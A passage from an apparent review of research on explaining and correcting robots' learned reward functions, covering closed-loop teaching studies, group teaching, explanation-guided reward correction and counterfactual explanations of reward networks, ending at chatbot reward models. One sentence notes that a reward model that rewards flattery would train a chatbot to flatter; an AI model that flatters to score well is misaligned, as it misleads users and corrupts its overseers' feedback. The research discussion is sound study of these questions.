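An exact learner would have ruled out 0 and −1 after the demonstration, then −3 and −5 after the wrong answer. With the particle filter, the wrong answer instead raises the combined share of 0 and −1 from 26% to 34%. A single wrong answer changes the estimate only moderately, which seems right when it could have been a slip. A second demonstration of the same detour would lower the share to 19%.

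Making beliefs less likely instead of removing them also suits how people learn. Huang and colleagues' driving studies had suggested that viewers infer rewards only approximately, so someone who has watched a detour may not have ruled out every belief it contradicts.

When an answer contradicts nearly all the particles, adjusting their shares would help very little, because hardly any are close to what the person seems to believe. The filter instead adds new particles in the half of the space that fits the answer. To choose the next demonstration, the algorithm samples 25 beliefs from the filter and compares the expected routes with the robot's, as in 2022.

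### The closed-loop study

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and analysed the results of 204, with 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations. Another also took a diagnostic test after each lesson and received feedback (the *partial* loop). The third had the *full* loop, which added remedial demonstrations and tests. Everyone learned about two of the earlier grid worlds, the delivery domain and the harder skateboard domain. The researchers told participants the reward features but not their weights. After the lessons, participants drew the robot's route on six new maps per domain.

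People in the full loop needed different amounts of remedial teaching. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the other groups the same number of demonstrations and tests as the median participant in the full loop, 11 in the delivery domain and 22 in the skateboard domain. They had to run the full-loop group first to find these medians, so differences between the earlier and later participants could have affected the results.

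The main measure was regret, which is how much less reward a person's route earned than the robot's. At the end, the researchers also asked participants to guess the weights and checked whether the signs were right. Some guesses are missing because of technical problems.

| Lesson | Mean regret | Right signs, delivery | Right signs, skateboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 34 of 66 | 36 of 66 |
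| Partial loop | 0.29 | 37 of 68 | 34 of 66 |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 40 of 68 | 37 of 68 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The partial loop did not differ significantly from either. Most of the effect came from the skateboard domain, where mean regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with demonstrations only (p = 0.014). In the delivery domain, mean regret inferred from the overall averages was about 0.15 with the full loop and 0.22 with demonstrations only. Correction may be more useful when a reward is hard to learn, or the easier domain may have left little room for improvement.

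This is the clearest benefit that any of Lee and colleagues' teaching methods has shown on overall test performance, although the researchers found no significant differences in how many routes were optimal. The full loop therefore made people's mistakes smaller, but may not have reduced how many they made.

It is also unclear which part of the loop helped. Regret fell by 0.13 between the first and second rows of the table, but by only 0.05 between the second and third. If those gaps are real, most of the benefit came from tests and feedback, and the remedial teaching added less. Both groups that took tests during teaching had practised drawing routes before the final test, while people who saw only demonstrations had not. This practice may have made them better planners without teaching them more about the reward.

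The guesses about weights also give little sign that the loop taught people more about the weights themselves. In every group and domain, between 52% and 59% of people got the signs right. Some of the others may have misunderstood the question, for example by writing the cost of an action as 1 instead of −1.

Participants did not report a benefit either. Their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.41), nor did their ratings of attention or of how much each demonstration or test had helped. In the skateboard domain, people rated the partial loop less usable than demonstrations alone (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006). Several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people find it frustrating to learn they have misunderstood something and then get no further help. A designer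 who looked only at these ratings would probably remove the tests, although the group that took them had, if anything, lower regret.

The study can't show whether the 2022 lessons moved too fast. All three groups received the new, smaller steps, so that change can't explain any difference between them. The study also had no group that only read the weights and no test on a later day.

### Explaining an answer and correcting a mistake

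Narayan added a later test and two techniques from classroom teaching. One is *self-explanation*, in which students explain their reasoning as they solve a problem. The other is the *erroneous example*, a wrong solution that students have to explain and correct. In an experiment by McLaren and colleagues, children learning about decimals worked on wrong answers based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that a decimal with more digits is always larger. These children did better than a control group on a delayed test.

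Narayan's thesis, dated May 2025, applies these techniques to the partial loop, with the same domains and the same fixed curriculum as Lee and colleagues' study. All participants saw the same demonstrations and the same test maps during the lesson, but did different things with the maps:

- The control group drew the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group drew the route and explained it in writing.
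- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the right one.

Narayan took the wrong routes from incorrect answers that Lee and colleagues' participants had given. For each map, Narayan used the most common incorrect answer if it made up a majority. Otherwise, Narayan looked for several wrong routes that implied the same misconception, such as the belief that mud is less than twice as bad as an action, and chose one to represent them.

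The study had 39 participants, 30 of whom came back for another test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan predicted that erroneous examples would lead to the best results and the control condition to the worst, on both the number of optimal routes and regret. Narayan predicted the same ranking for the change in each measure between the two tests, and expected participants to find erroneous examples the most helpful and the most taxing. The results supported none of these six hypotheses. The p-values for the test results ranged from 0.53 to 0.93.

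The thesis's abstract nevertheless reports that the findings suggest better retention, referring to changes between the two tests. On average, the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups drew more optimal routes on the second test than on the first, and the control group drew fewer. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group and rose in the control group. But neither pattern was close to significant (p = 0.59 for optimal routes and 0.23 for regret), and only eight people from the self-explanation group took the second test. An overnight improvement is also hard to call retention, since people cannot retain more than they knew the day before. Chance or practice on the first test could explain the improvement.

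The study was too small to show that the techniques don't work. It had 12 to 14 people per group, and Narayan estimates that it needed at least 20, and perhaps 40. Some participants also wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may have had little chance to benefit.

In the pilots, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Narayan suggests that erroneous examples may have contradicted people's beliefs and confused them, so that they felt they understood less. If so, people will tend to give lower helpfulness ratings to a method meant to correct them.

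### What people wrote about their reasoning

The written explanations are the most useful part of Narayan's study, because earlier researchers had relied mostly on optional comments. Two coders sorted 363 explanations into five categories. They agreed on 78% of those both had coded, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63. Narayan calls this moderate agreement.

Narayan then classified each of the 25 people who had written explanations by the kind they gave most often.

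| Most frequent kind of explanation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Features, their costs and the trade-offs between them | 15 |
| The goal or the instructions | 4 |
| How confused or confident the person felt | 3 |
| Imitation of earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One of the 15 described "testing my theory of green's value" (green was the disguised charging station). People in this category tended to do better than the others on both tests, though the participant in the "other" category did better than them on some measures.

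Narayan concludes that these results support the assumption behind most of this research, that people infer a reward from demonstrations much as inverse reinforcement learning does. The evidence is suggestive, but the comparison groups contain only one to four people each. People who had already worked out the reward would find it easier to write about costs, so the reasoning may have resulted from their success rather than caused it. Talking about costs and trade-offs is also very different from computing which weights are consistent with a route.

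The instructions may also have prompted this kind of reasoning, as they may have in Lee and colleagues' 2021 studies. The thesis doesn't say whether its participants knew the reward features in advance, but it reuses the domains and curriculum of the closed-loop study, whose participants did know them. Asking participants to explain their reasoning may matter too, because "I copied the last one" can feel like a poor answer.

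In Lage and colleagues' study, by contrast, most people who learned about an unfamiliar medical treatment said they matched new cases to old ones. The difference probably comes more from the domains and instructions than from the people. A cleaner test would leave the features unnamed and ask only half of the participants for explanations, to see whether the other half made the same mistakes.

### Letting people ask for demonstrations

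In a closed loop, the algorithm works out what a person has misunderstood. Another possibility is to let people decide for themselves what they want to see. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, compared three ways of spending a budget of 25 examples, each of which showed the robot's action in one situation:

- *Direct*: an algorithm chose all the examples, using Huang and colleagues' method.
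- *Custom*: participants set up situations themselves, for instance by moving the robot or removing a landmark, and saw what it would do.
- *Hybrid*: participants divided the budget between the two. The algorithm's examples came in sequences of five.

For the hybrid version, Qian and Unhelkar built their own system, AI Teacher. It tracks a probability for each of 24 to 32 reward functions that a person might believe, and plans several examples ahead instead of choosing the best next example each time. It generates the candidate reward functions by shuffling the true weights among the features. For the delivery robot, one candidate would make mud worth 3.5 and recharging −3. No candidate would represent a person who has all the signs right but thinks mud is worth only −1.2, so a teacher with this model couldn't detect that mistake.

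Each of the 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, using a different method for each. A rescue robot had a fixed order of priorities (fires first, then debris, then patients), a second robot had to enter the nearest odd-numbered door, and a third sorted waste from a conveyor belt. Participants then answered 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do and ranked its objectives.

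Overall, participants got 75% of the questions right. Scores were higher with the hybrid method than with the direct one for all three robots, and about the same with the hybrid and custom methods. The largest gap Qian and Unhelkar report was for the waste-sorting robot, where people scored 90% with the hybrid method and 68% with the direct one. But the method had no significant effect on how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or ranked objectives (p = 0.22). Each person used only one method per robot, so the 90% and 68% scores come from eight people each.

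Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the hybrid method combined participants' requests with a different algorithm for choosing the other examples. The custom method is a better comparison. If people who choose all their own examples really do about as well as those who get some from an algorithm, perhaps they already have a good idea of what they don't know. In these tasks, however, all the important objects were visible on screen. A person who had never thought about recharging would be unlikely to ask what the delivery robot does near a charging station.

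Participants liked having control. Of the 24, 92% rated the custom examples as important to their learning, and three quarters wanted to choose their own mix of custom and algorithm-chosen examples. The teaching method also had a barely significant effect on how they rated the learning experience (p = 0.049). Some said they used custom examples to check their theories about the robot's priorities, in effect setting their own tests. Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with their closed loop supplying the algorithm's share of the examples.

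How hard a robot was to understand had little to do with the number of states in its task. Many people quickly understood the waste-sorting robot, whose task has about 80,000 states. They struggled most with the door-finding robot, whose task has only 400. That robot sometimes drove backwards, which Qian and Unhelkar think violated people's expectations of how a robot moves.

### Teaching a group

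Robots often work with teams, and teaching each member separately takes time. After an earthquake, for example, a group of strangers might have to learn quickly how a supply robot deals with rubble and when it recharges. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) began to extend the methods for individuals to such groups. This is difficult because everyone sees the same demonstrations but may hold different beliefs.

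*Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to choose demonstrations for a group. The teacher can consider the beliefs of the member who knows least, the beliefs of the member who knows most, the group's *common* belief, or its *joint* belief. The common belief contains what every member believes possible, and the joint belief contains what at least one member believes possible. If three people think that m lies between −4 and −2, between −3.5 and −1, and between −6 and −2, their common belief is −3.5 to −2 and their joint belief is −6 to −1. The joint belief produced the most informative demonstrations. It is wider than the common belief, so it leads the teacher to consider more varied expectations.

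The researchers tested these strategies on 300 simulated teams of three. Each simulated learner had its own particle filter and either a novice's or a proficient learner's ability to learn from demonstrations. The researchers estimated both levels from participants' data in Lee and colleagues' closed-loop study. Feedback improved a learner's ability for the rest of the current topic, more so after a wrong answer than after a right one. A lesson continued until all three members had learned its content.

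On average, a team needed 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback when its members learned together, and 17.1 when the teacher taught them one after another. Group teaching saves the teacher a lot of time, but each group member went through roughly a third more rounds than a person taught individually, who needed about 5.7. Group members did not learn significantly more from the extra rounds. The average share of a learner's belief that fell within the robot's behaviour equivalence class was 0.64 for groups and 0.59 for individual teaching.

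The choice among the four group strategies had no significant effect on the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or final knowledge (p = 0.16). However, the best strategy depended on the team. Combined beliefs suited teams with only proficient learners, while a focus on one member suited teams with only novices. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore recommend estimating people's ability during the lesson and switching strategy if necessary. The size of a difference matters more than its significance here, because p-values in a simulation partly reflect how many teams the researchers chose to run.

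These learners follow much the same rules as the teacher's model of them, so they are easier to teach than people. Other recent work on adaptive teaching has the same limitation. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a method that fits demonstrations to a user's current beliefs about the reward, but leaves studies with people to future work.

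The simulated team members also never talk to each other. In a real team, someone who understood why the robot avoids rubble could explain it to the others, or someone who misunderstood could confidently tell them something false. Either could easily matter more than which member's beliefs the teacher took into account.

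## Explanations that help people correct a learned reward

Closed-loop lessons are designed to change what a person believes about the robot's reward, which is assumed to be correct. But a reward learned from people may be wrong, and an explanation can then help a person correct it. The robot shows what it has learned, and the person looks for a difference between that and what they want. They choose their next demonstration or answer to address the difference, and the robot updates its reward and shows the result again.

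The delivery robot values mud at −1, but its owner wants it to use −3. Fifty more demonstrations on dry maps would not correct this, but demonstrating one two-action detour around a patch of mud would show the robot that mud is worth −2 or less. Sanneman and Shah proposed explaining rewards partly so that people could focus their teaching on such errors, but they did not test whether this works.

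### Right behaviour for the wrong reasons

People who want to correct a robot's learned reward need to know how certain each weight is. A weight of −3 for mud that the robot inferred from twenty muddy maps probably needs no more attention, but the same −3 might be a guess from a single ambiguous route. People who only want to predict the robot can usually ignore this uncertainty, because the robot acts on its best estimate either way.

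People also need to know why the robot does the right thing. Suppose that on every training map, the muddy squares are exactly the ones shaded by trees. The robot learns to go around these squares, as its owner wants. It could have learned a reward of −3 for mud and 0 for shade, or the reverse. The table compares the two rewards on a straight route of six actions and a detour of eight.

| Map | Route | Total if mud is worth −3 | Total if shade is worth −3 |
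|---|---|---|---|
| Training: mud in the shade | Straight | −9 | −9 |
| Training: mud in the shade | Round | −8 | −8 |
| New: mud in the sun | Straight | −9 | −6 |
| New: mud in the sun | Round | −8 | −8 |

The totals are the same on every training route, however many routes the owner demonstrates. But a robot that has learned to avoid shade will drive straight through mud that is in the sun. Someone who watched it on the training maps could predict every move it made there and still miss the fault.

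The owner could find the fault by asking what makes a muddy, shaded square bad. One robot would answer "mud −3, shade 0" and the other "mud 0, shade −3". The owner doesn't have to think of sunlit mud, or wait for the robot to encounter it, because the explanation of a familiar square reveals the fault.

### Correcting a reward by judging its explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, built a correction loop around questions like this one. Their method, REVEALE, starts from pairs of trajectories that somebody has ranked. Instead of settling on one reward function R, it keeps a probability for each candidate:

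P(R | rankings) ∝ P(R) × ∏ exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

Here τ₁ is the better trajectory of each pair, R(τ) is a trajectory's total reward, and β sets how strongly a ranking counts against rewards that disagree with it. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The agent takes the most probable reward function. A tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the agent to explain the reward there.
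2. The agent gives the reward and a *feature attribution*, a number for how much each feature contributed.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester can supply the correct attribution. Otherwise, the agent draws another reward function from the distribution and explains that one too, and the tester chooses the explanation that is closer to the right reasoning.
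5. The agent discards reward functions whose explanations don't fit this feedback, and repeats the process until it passes every test.

Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has only encountered dogs with their owners. It might have learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs, when it should stop for pedestrians or dogs. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) adds illustrative attributions for a car approaching both: 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low attribution for dogs suggests that the car may not stop for a dog on its own. A tester can discover this without having thought of stray dogs beforehand, but must notice that 0.15 is too low.

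### How much an explanation can settle

The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, which measures how much the reward changes when a feature changes slightly. For a linear reward R = w · φ, the gradient is w, so the delivery robot's explanation would be (−3, 3.5, −1) for every square.

Mahmud and colleagues found that one correct gradient from the tester removes all ambiguity about a linear reward. This is because writing down the correct gradient amounts to writing down the reward function. If people could do that reliably, the robot would not need to learn the reward from them.

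Choosing between two explanations asks less of the tester. Each choice puts a half-space constraint on the weights, like those from demonstrations. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that removing x% of the possible weights takes, on average,

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices between random explanations, or about seven for 99%. They acknowledge that real explanations may not be random in the way the proof needs. The proof also assumes that the tester never makes a mistake and judges similarity by the same formula as the agent.

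The formula seems to overestimate how much the choices rule out when there are few features. It assumes that every choice halves the set of remaining weights, but weights close to the true ones usually fall on the same side of a constraint, so they tend to remain. With two features and constraints in random directions, k choices leave 1/(k + 1) of the possible directions on average. Seven choices would therefore leave an eighth, whereas the formula predicts less than a hundredth. The halving estimate becomes more accurate as the number of features grows. In Mahmud and colleagues' experiments with linear rewards, accuracy reached its maximum at 64 explanations.

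Saliency maps rule out fewer reward functions, because here they show only the size of the gradient, not its sign. Even a perfect map for the delivery robot, (3, 3.5, 1), fits eight reward functions, including one that rewards mud. With d features, a map can fit up to 2ᵈ reward functions.

### Five domains and no human testers

Each of the five test domains contains a trap like the shaded mud. The table shows an agent's average reward in new situations after it learned either from ranked trajectories alone or from ranked trajectories plus choices between explanations.

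| Domain | What the training data leave unclear | Trajectories alone | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Whether water is bad or the places where it lay | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Whether to stop for dogs without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | Whether lava, which never appears, is bad | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
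| AVNav | Whether good phone reception makes a road better, when such roads tend to have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Whether the colours of coins and enemies matter | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

The first three rewards are linear, and the other two are represented by neural networks. More trajectories could not replace explanations. Accuracy at ranking new trajectories stopped improving after 128 ranked pairs for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural network rewards, because the extra pairs added no information about the unclear features.

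Mahmud and colleagues write that learning from feedback on any of their explanation types works better than learning from trajectories alone. But in DogWalk, agents that learned from saliency maps did far worse than agents that learned without explanations, apparently because the maps identified dogs as important without showing whether stopping for them was good or bad.

No people took part. The testers were presumably programs with access to the true reward, since Mahmud and colleagues average their results over 60 random seeds and describe the ideal feedback as coming from an "Oracle". Their 2024 paper allows for either a human or an automated critic. A program can compare two lists of attributions exactly, and do so 64 times without tiring, but a person might find the lists hard to tell apart or prefer one for a reason unrelated to the formula.

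### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

REVEALE relies on the tester to find faults in the learned reward, whereas in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) the robot looks for gaps itself. For example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at very different distances. The robot can't determine from these demonstrations whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to keep a consistent distance.

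The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation expected from simulated people who were or were not paying attention to that feature, and picks out the features the person probably neglected. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It treats the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the laptop, and relies on the earlier ones for everything else.

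Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Before giving three new demonstrations, participants received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current best trajectory, or heard which feature it was unsure about. Each person tried all three conditions. The researchers had told everyone the four objectives, and the feature the robot named was always the right one.

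The learned reward improved only when an explanation named the feature. The score rose by 0.021 after an explanation, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot (p < 0.001 for both comparisons with the explanation).

However, this result depends on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When all three conditions used the same interpretation, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Without the special interpretation, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the score by −0.017, much like the others. A robot that has named a feature can reasonably assume that people attended to it, so the complete system's advantage is fair, but it is weak evidence that people gave better demonstrations.

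The explanation changed what people demonstrated. Most reported emphasising the named feature, and they let the other features vary more. After watching the robot's trajectory, they often emphasised the wrong feature. The explanation did not significantly reduce their workload. Five people preferred hearing the explanation, and five preferred watching the robot.

### Asking questions instead

If the robot asks for another demonstration, the person has to try again to demonstrate a feature they have already struggled with. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead generates two trajectories and asks which is better. The paper describes two ways to focus these questions on the neglected feature.

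One is an *informed prior*, which changes the robot's starting belief. It keeps the estimates for well-taught features, pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, and makes the belief about the laptop completely flat. The robot then asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, which will tend to be about two trajectories that differ in distance from the laptop. An ordinary robot would start from everything it inferred from the demonstrations, including its mistaken conclusion about the laptop, and use its early questions to undo that mistake.

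The other is an explanation, which names the feature and asks the person to focus on it. The robot interprets the answers accordingly. It models the chance that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ[φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)]))

where βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to feature i. After an explanation, the robot sets β to zero for every feature it hasn't named.

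In simulations, the informed prior alone scored 13.0% higher than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. But if the robot wrongly decides that a feature was neglected, it throws away a good estimate and has to relearn it.

Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people in a simulation of the coffee task. Each participant worked with both the ordinary and the informed prior, with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten about one that had learned too little about the distance to a person. Participants gave only preferences, because a program had supplied the flawed demonstrations.

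| Prior | Feature named | Learned reward compared with the first row | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed | No | Higher (p = 0.003) | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary | Yes | Higher (p = 0.001) | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed | Yes | Higher (p < 0.001) | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward overall (p < 0.001), and combining it with the informed prior improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate gains. When the feature was named, people also found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). They did not feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to learn (p = 0.113), and their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. The informed prior had no significant overall effect on workload or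 on these three ratings, but how much easier the questions became when the feature was named depended on the robot's starting prior (p = 0.025).

As in the earlier study, naming a feature changes both what people attend to and how the robot's model treats their answers, and none of the four conditions separates these effects. Everyone also started from the same simulated demonstrations, so the small p-values show that the result is consistent across people but not whether it would hold for other mistakes a robot might make.

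Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. A person who looks only at mud will always choose the cleaner route, even if it takes fifty more actions. Their answers show that mud is bad, but not how many extra actions are worth taking to avoid a patch. In the simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned with explanations improved quickly and then got worse, as the weight on that feature grew relative to the others. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but have not tested when to do so.

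### When the person is missing part of the reward

A robot can also use words to correct a person's idea of the reward. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a robot that coaches a human partner by stating the part of the reward the person is missing. Lee and colleagues' closed loop instead responds to a mistake with another demonstration.

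The robot watches its partner's actions and estimates which reward function would explain them, using a hidden Markov model to infer something unseen (what the partner knows) from the sequence of visible actions. It then works out which component is missing, using a decision model for situations that an agent can't observe fully, and describes that component in words. If a co-worker on the delivery task took sensible routes but kept walking through mud, the robot might infer that they didn't know mud carried a penalty and tell them. This approach suits someone who is unaware of a feature better than someone who has its weight slightly wrong.

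Tabrez and colleagues tested the method with people who played a colour-based version of sudoku alongside a robot arm, with different participants in each condition. The experiment is about how well a robot can correct a person's reward function, so it can't show whether explanations help people correct a robot's.

### From understanding to correction

Nobody has yet shown that people who understand a learned reward better also correct it better. In the closest study, Merker and colleagues asked participants whether they understood the purpose of the questions, but did not test what participants knew about the robot's reward. A robot that says it is unsure about the laptop doesn't reveal whether it currently ignores the laptop, keeps too far away from it or steers towards it. People can follow the request to focus on the laptop without knowing this.

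People who understand a robot's mistake may still not be able to demonstrate the correction. The person teaching the robot to carry coffee may know exactly what it has got wrong but be unable to keep the cup upright, stay low and avoid the laptop in one movement. Asking the person to choose between trajectories removes that difficulty. When Merker and colleagues compared their two studies, people rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for guiding the arm (p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

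A direct test would measure what people know about the robot's reward before they correct it, then check whether those who know more give corrections that improve it more. The robot would have to interpret everyone's corrections in the same way. The demonstrations people gave after watching the robot's trajectory already allow a rough version of this test, since some participants emphasised the neglected feature and others didn't. But with only 12 people doing two tasks each, it could detect only a large difference.

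## Explaining rewards represented by neural networks

A robot can name the feature it is unsure about only if its reward function has named features. Merker and colleagues' robot had a list of four objectives, but a reward function represented by a neural network may have no such list. The network takes in raw information, such as an image of a map or the text of a chatbot's answer, and produces a number through a calculation that may involve billions of parameters.

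### What a person can no longer read off

If the delivery robot's reward comes from a network that takes the whole map as input, the network's parameters play the role of weights, but no single parameter stands for mud. Changing one might alter the reward for mud, for recharging and for driving along a wall at once, so a list of the parameters would be useless to a person.

The penalty for mud may also depend on where the mud is. A linear reward subtracts 3 for every patch, but a network might subtract 3 on open ground and only 1 beside a charging station. The robot would then take a two-action detour around mud on open ground but drive straight through mud beside the station. Someone who had seen only the detour would reasonably but wrongly predict another one beside the station.

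This undermines the arithmetic behind methods such as SCOT. The detour still shows that the robot's route has at least as high a total reward as the alternative, but the network parameters that fit this comparison do not form a half-space, so linear programming cannot find the redundant comparisons. The size of the remaining region is not a good measure of learning either, because many different settings of the parameters compute exactly the same reward. (Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, changes nothing.)

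One remedy is to learn the reward in a simpler form, such as a decision tree, but the simpler form can be less accurate. The alternative is to keep the network and explain the numbers it produces.

### Pairs of trajectories with their rewards

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward network by comparing the rewards it gives to two versions of the same episode. In the paper's illustration, a car drives straight ahead and gets a reward of 4. In the counterfactual version, it swerves towards the next lane and gets 2. A person might conclude that the network penalises swerving or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, and would need another pair of episodes to tell which.

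Each explanation shows two short trajectory segments that start in the same state, with the average reward per step of each. Lee and colleagues used the routes a learner might expect as alternatives, but here an algorithm looks for alternatives that make good explanations in general. The viewer also sees the rewards, so they don't have to assume the agent behaves optimally.

Wehner and colleagues took six criteria for a good counterfactual from earlier research on explanation.

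| Criterion | What the algorithm looks for |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward, in either direction |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two pieces |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change that earlier pairs have not covered |
| State importance | A starting point where the agent's policy strongly favours some actions |
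| Realisticness | A counterfactual with a higher average reward than the original |
| Sparsity | Short pieces |

The algorithm scales each criterion to between 0 and 1 and takes their weighted sum. The criteria often conflict. For example, two long and very different pieces can have very different rewards, which improves validity but worsens sparsity and proximity. In the car example, validity is 2, but realisticness is −2 because the counterfactual has the lower reward. The paper's formula for state importance, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is highest when the policy gives every action the same probability, so it would select the wrong states if the researchers used it as printed.

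They compared three ways to generate the pairs:

- *Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization* (MCTO) adapts a search method from game-playing programs. From each state of the original trajectory, it tries out possible sequences of actions, scores the resulting pairs on the six criteria, and builds up the most promising alternative step by step.
- *Deviate and Continue* makes the agent leave the original path for three steps, then lets it follow its usual policy until the piece ends. It does this from every state and keeps the best pair.
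- The random method picks a starting point and actions by chance.

| Method | Average quality | Seconds per pair | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTO | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.76 |
| Deviate and Continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 4.96 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.41 |

These quality scores measure only how well each method met the criteria, so the researchers needed a learner to test whether the pairs taught anything.

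### A network as the pupil

The learner was another neural network standing in for a person, and no people took part. Wehner and colleagues call this kind of *proxy learner* a "proxy-human model".

The agent worked in a burning building, laid out as a grid, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. The researchers trained the agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its trajectories, and used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward network from them. The explanations were about this network, which sometimes gave quite different rewards to apparently similar situations.

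For each method, the researchers trained ten proxy learners on 800 pairs. The learners saw 46 handmade features of each piece, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the nearest person, but not the grid itself. They learned to predict the average reward of each piece in a pair and the difference between the two. The researchers then tested them on 600 new pairs from all three methods and scored them by the correlation between their predictions and the network's actual rewards.

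Learners taught with MCTO's pairs did best. Those taught with Deviate and Continue did significantly worse (p < 0.001), and those taught with random pairs did much worse still. Even the best correlations were no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few examples or that the features may have left out something important.

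All three methods produce pairs, so the experiment cannot show that a pair teaches more than two unrelated trajectories would if shown with their rewards. The scoring also suits some tasks better than others. Every run in the burning building lasts 75 steps, so average rewards and correlations are reasonable measures there. On the delivery robot's maps, dry routes of six and sixteen actions both average −1, although the shorter one is much better. And because a correlation ignores any constant added to every prediction, a learner who overestimated every step's reward by 1 could get a perfect score while believing that detours carry no penalty.

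### What a proxy learner can show about people

A proxy learner can show that an explanation contains usable information, and it makes it easier to compare many versions. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 sets of weights for the six criteria and trained ten networks on each, a comparison that would require a very large study with people. Higher weights on validity were associated with better learning, while higher weights on sparsity made little difference or were associated with slightly worse learning.

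The sparsity result, for example, may not carry over to people. A network can compare dozens of features at once, so a long pair is no harder for it than a short one. Wehner and colleagues warn against concluding that people don't benefit from short explanations. The program also received the distance to the nearest person as an input, whereas people would have to notice for themselves that it might matter, and few would study 800 pairs.

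The results also depended on which program was learning. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear model, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and Deviate and Continue beat MCTO. They regard this as weak evidence against MCTO because the linear model learned so little. But if the better method depends on the program, there is little reason to assume that people would agree with the network. The best weights were not stable either. The main text reports the same best set for both methods, but the appendix lists different ones for predicting differences.

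A poor result from a proxy learner also would not show that people cannot learn from the explanations, because people have knowledge that the program lacks. For example, someone who sees an agent walk past a trapped person can guess what is wrong from a single pair. Wehner and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that the explanations inform people, and that they tested only one learned reward in one environment.

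### Reward models for language systems

The best-known reward networks today are the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives a single score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that its scores r predict which response a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

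If response A scores 2 points more than response B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. If the reward model gives extra points for flattery, the chatbot will probably learn to flatter.

The score does not show why a response scored highly. The reason could be its correctness, its length or its tidy headings, which often occur together, like mud and shade in the earlier example.

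### Editing a response to test a reason

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test a proposed reason by changing the response and checking whether the score moves. Their method starts with two responses to the same prompt and works as follows:

1. A language model, the explainer, suggests behaviours that might account for the difference in score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".
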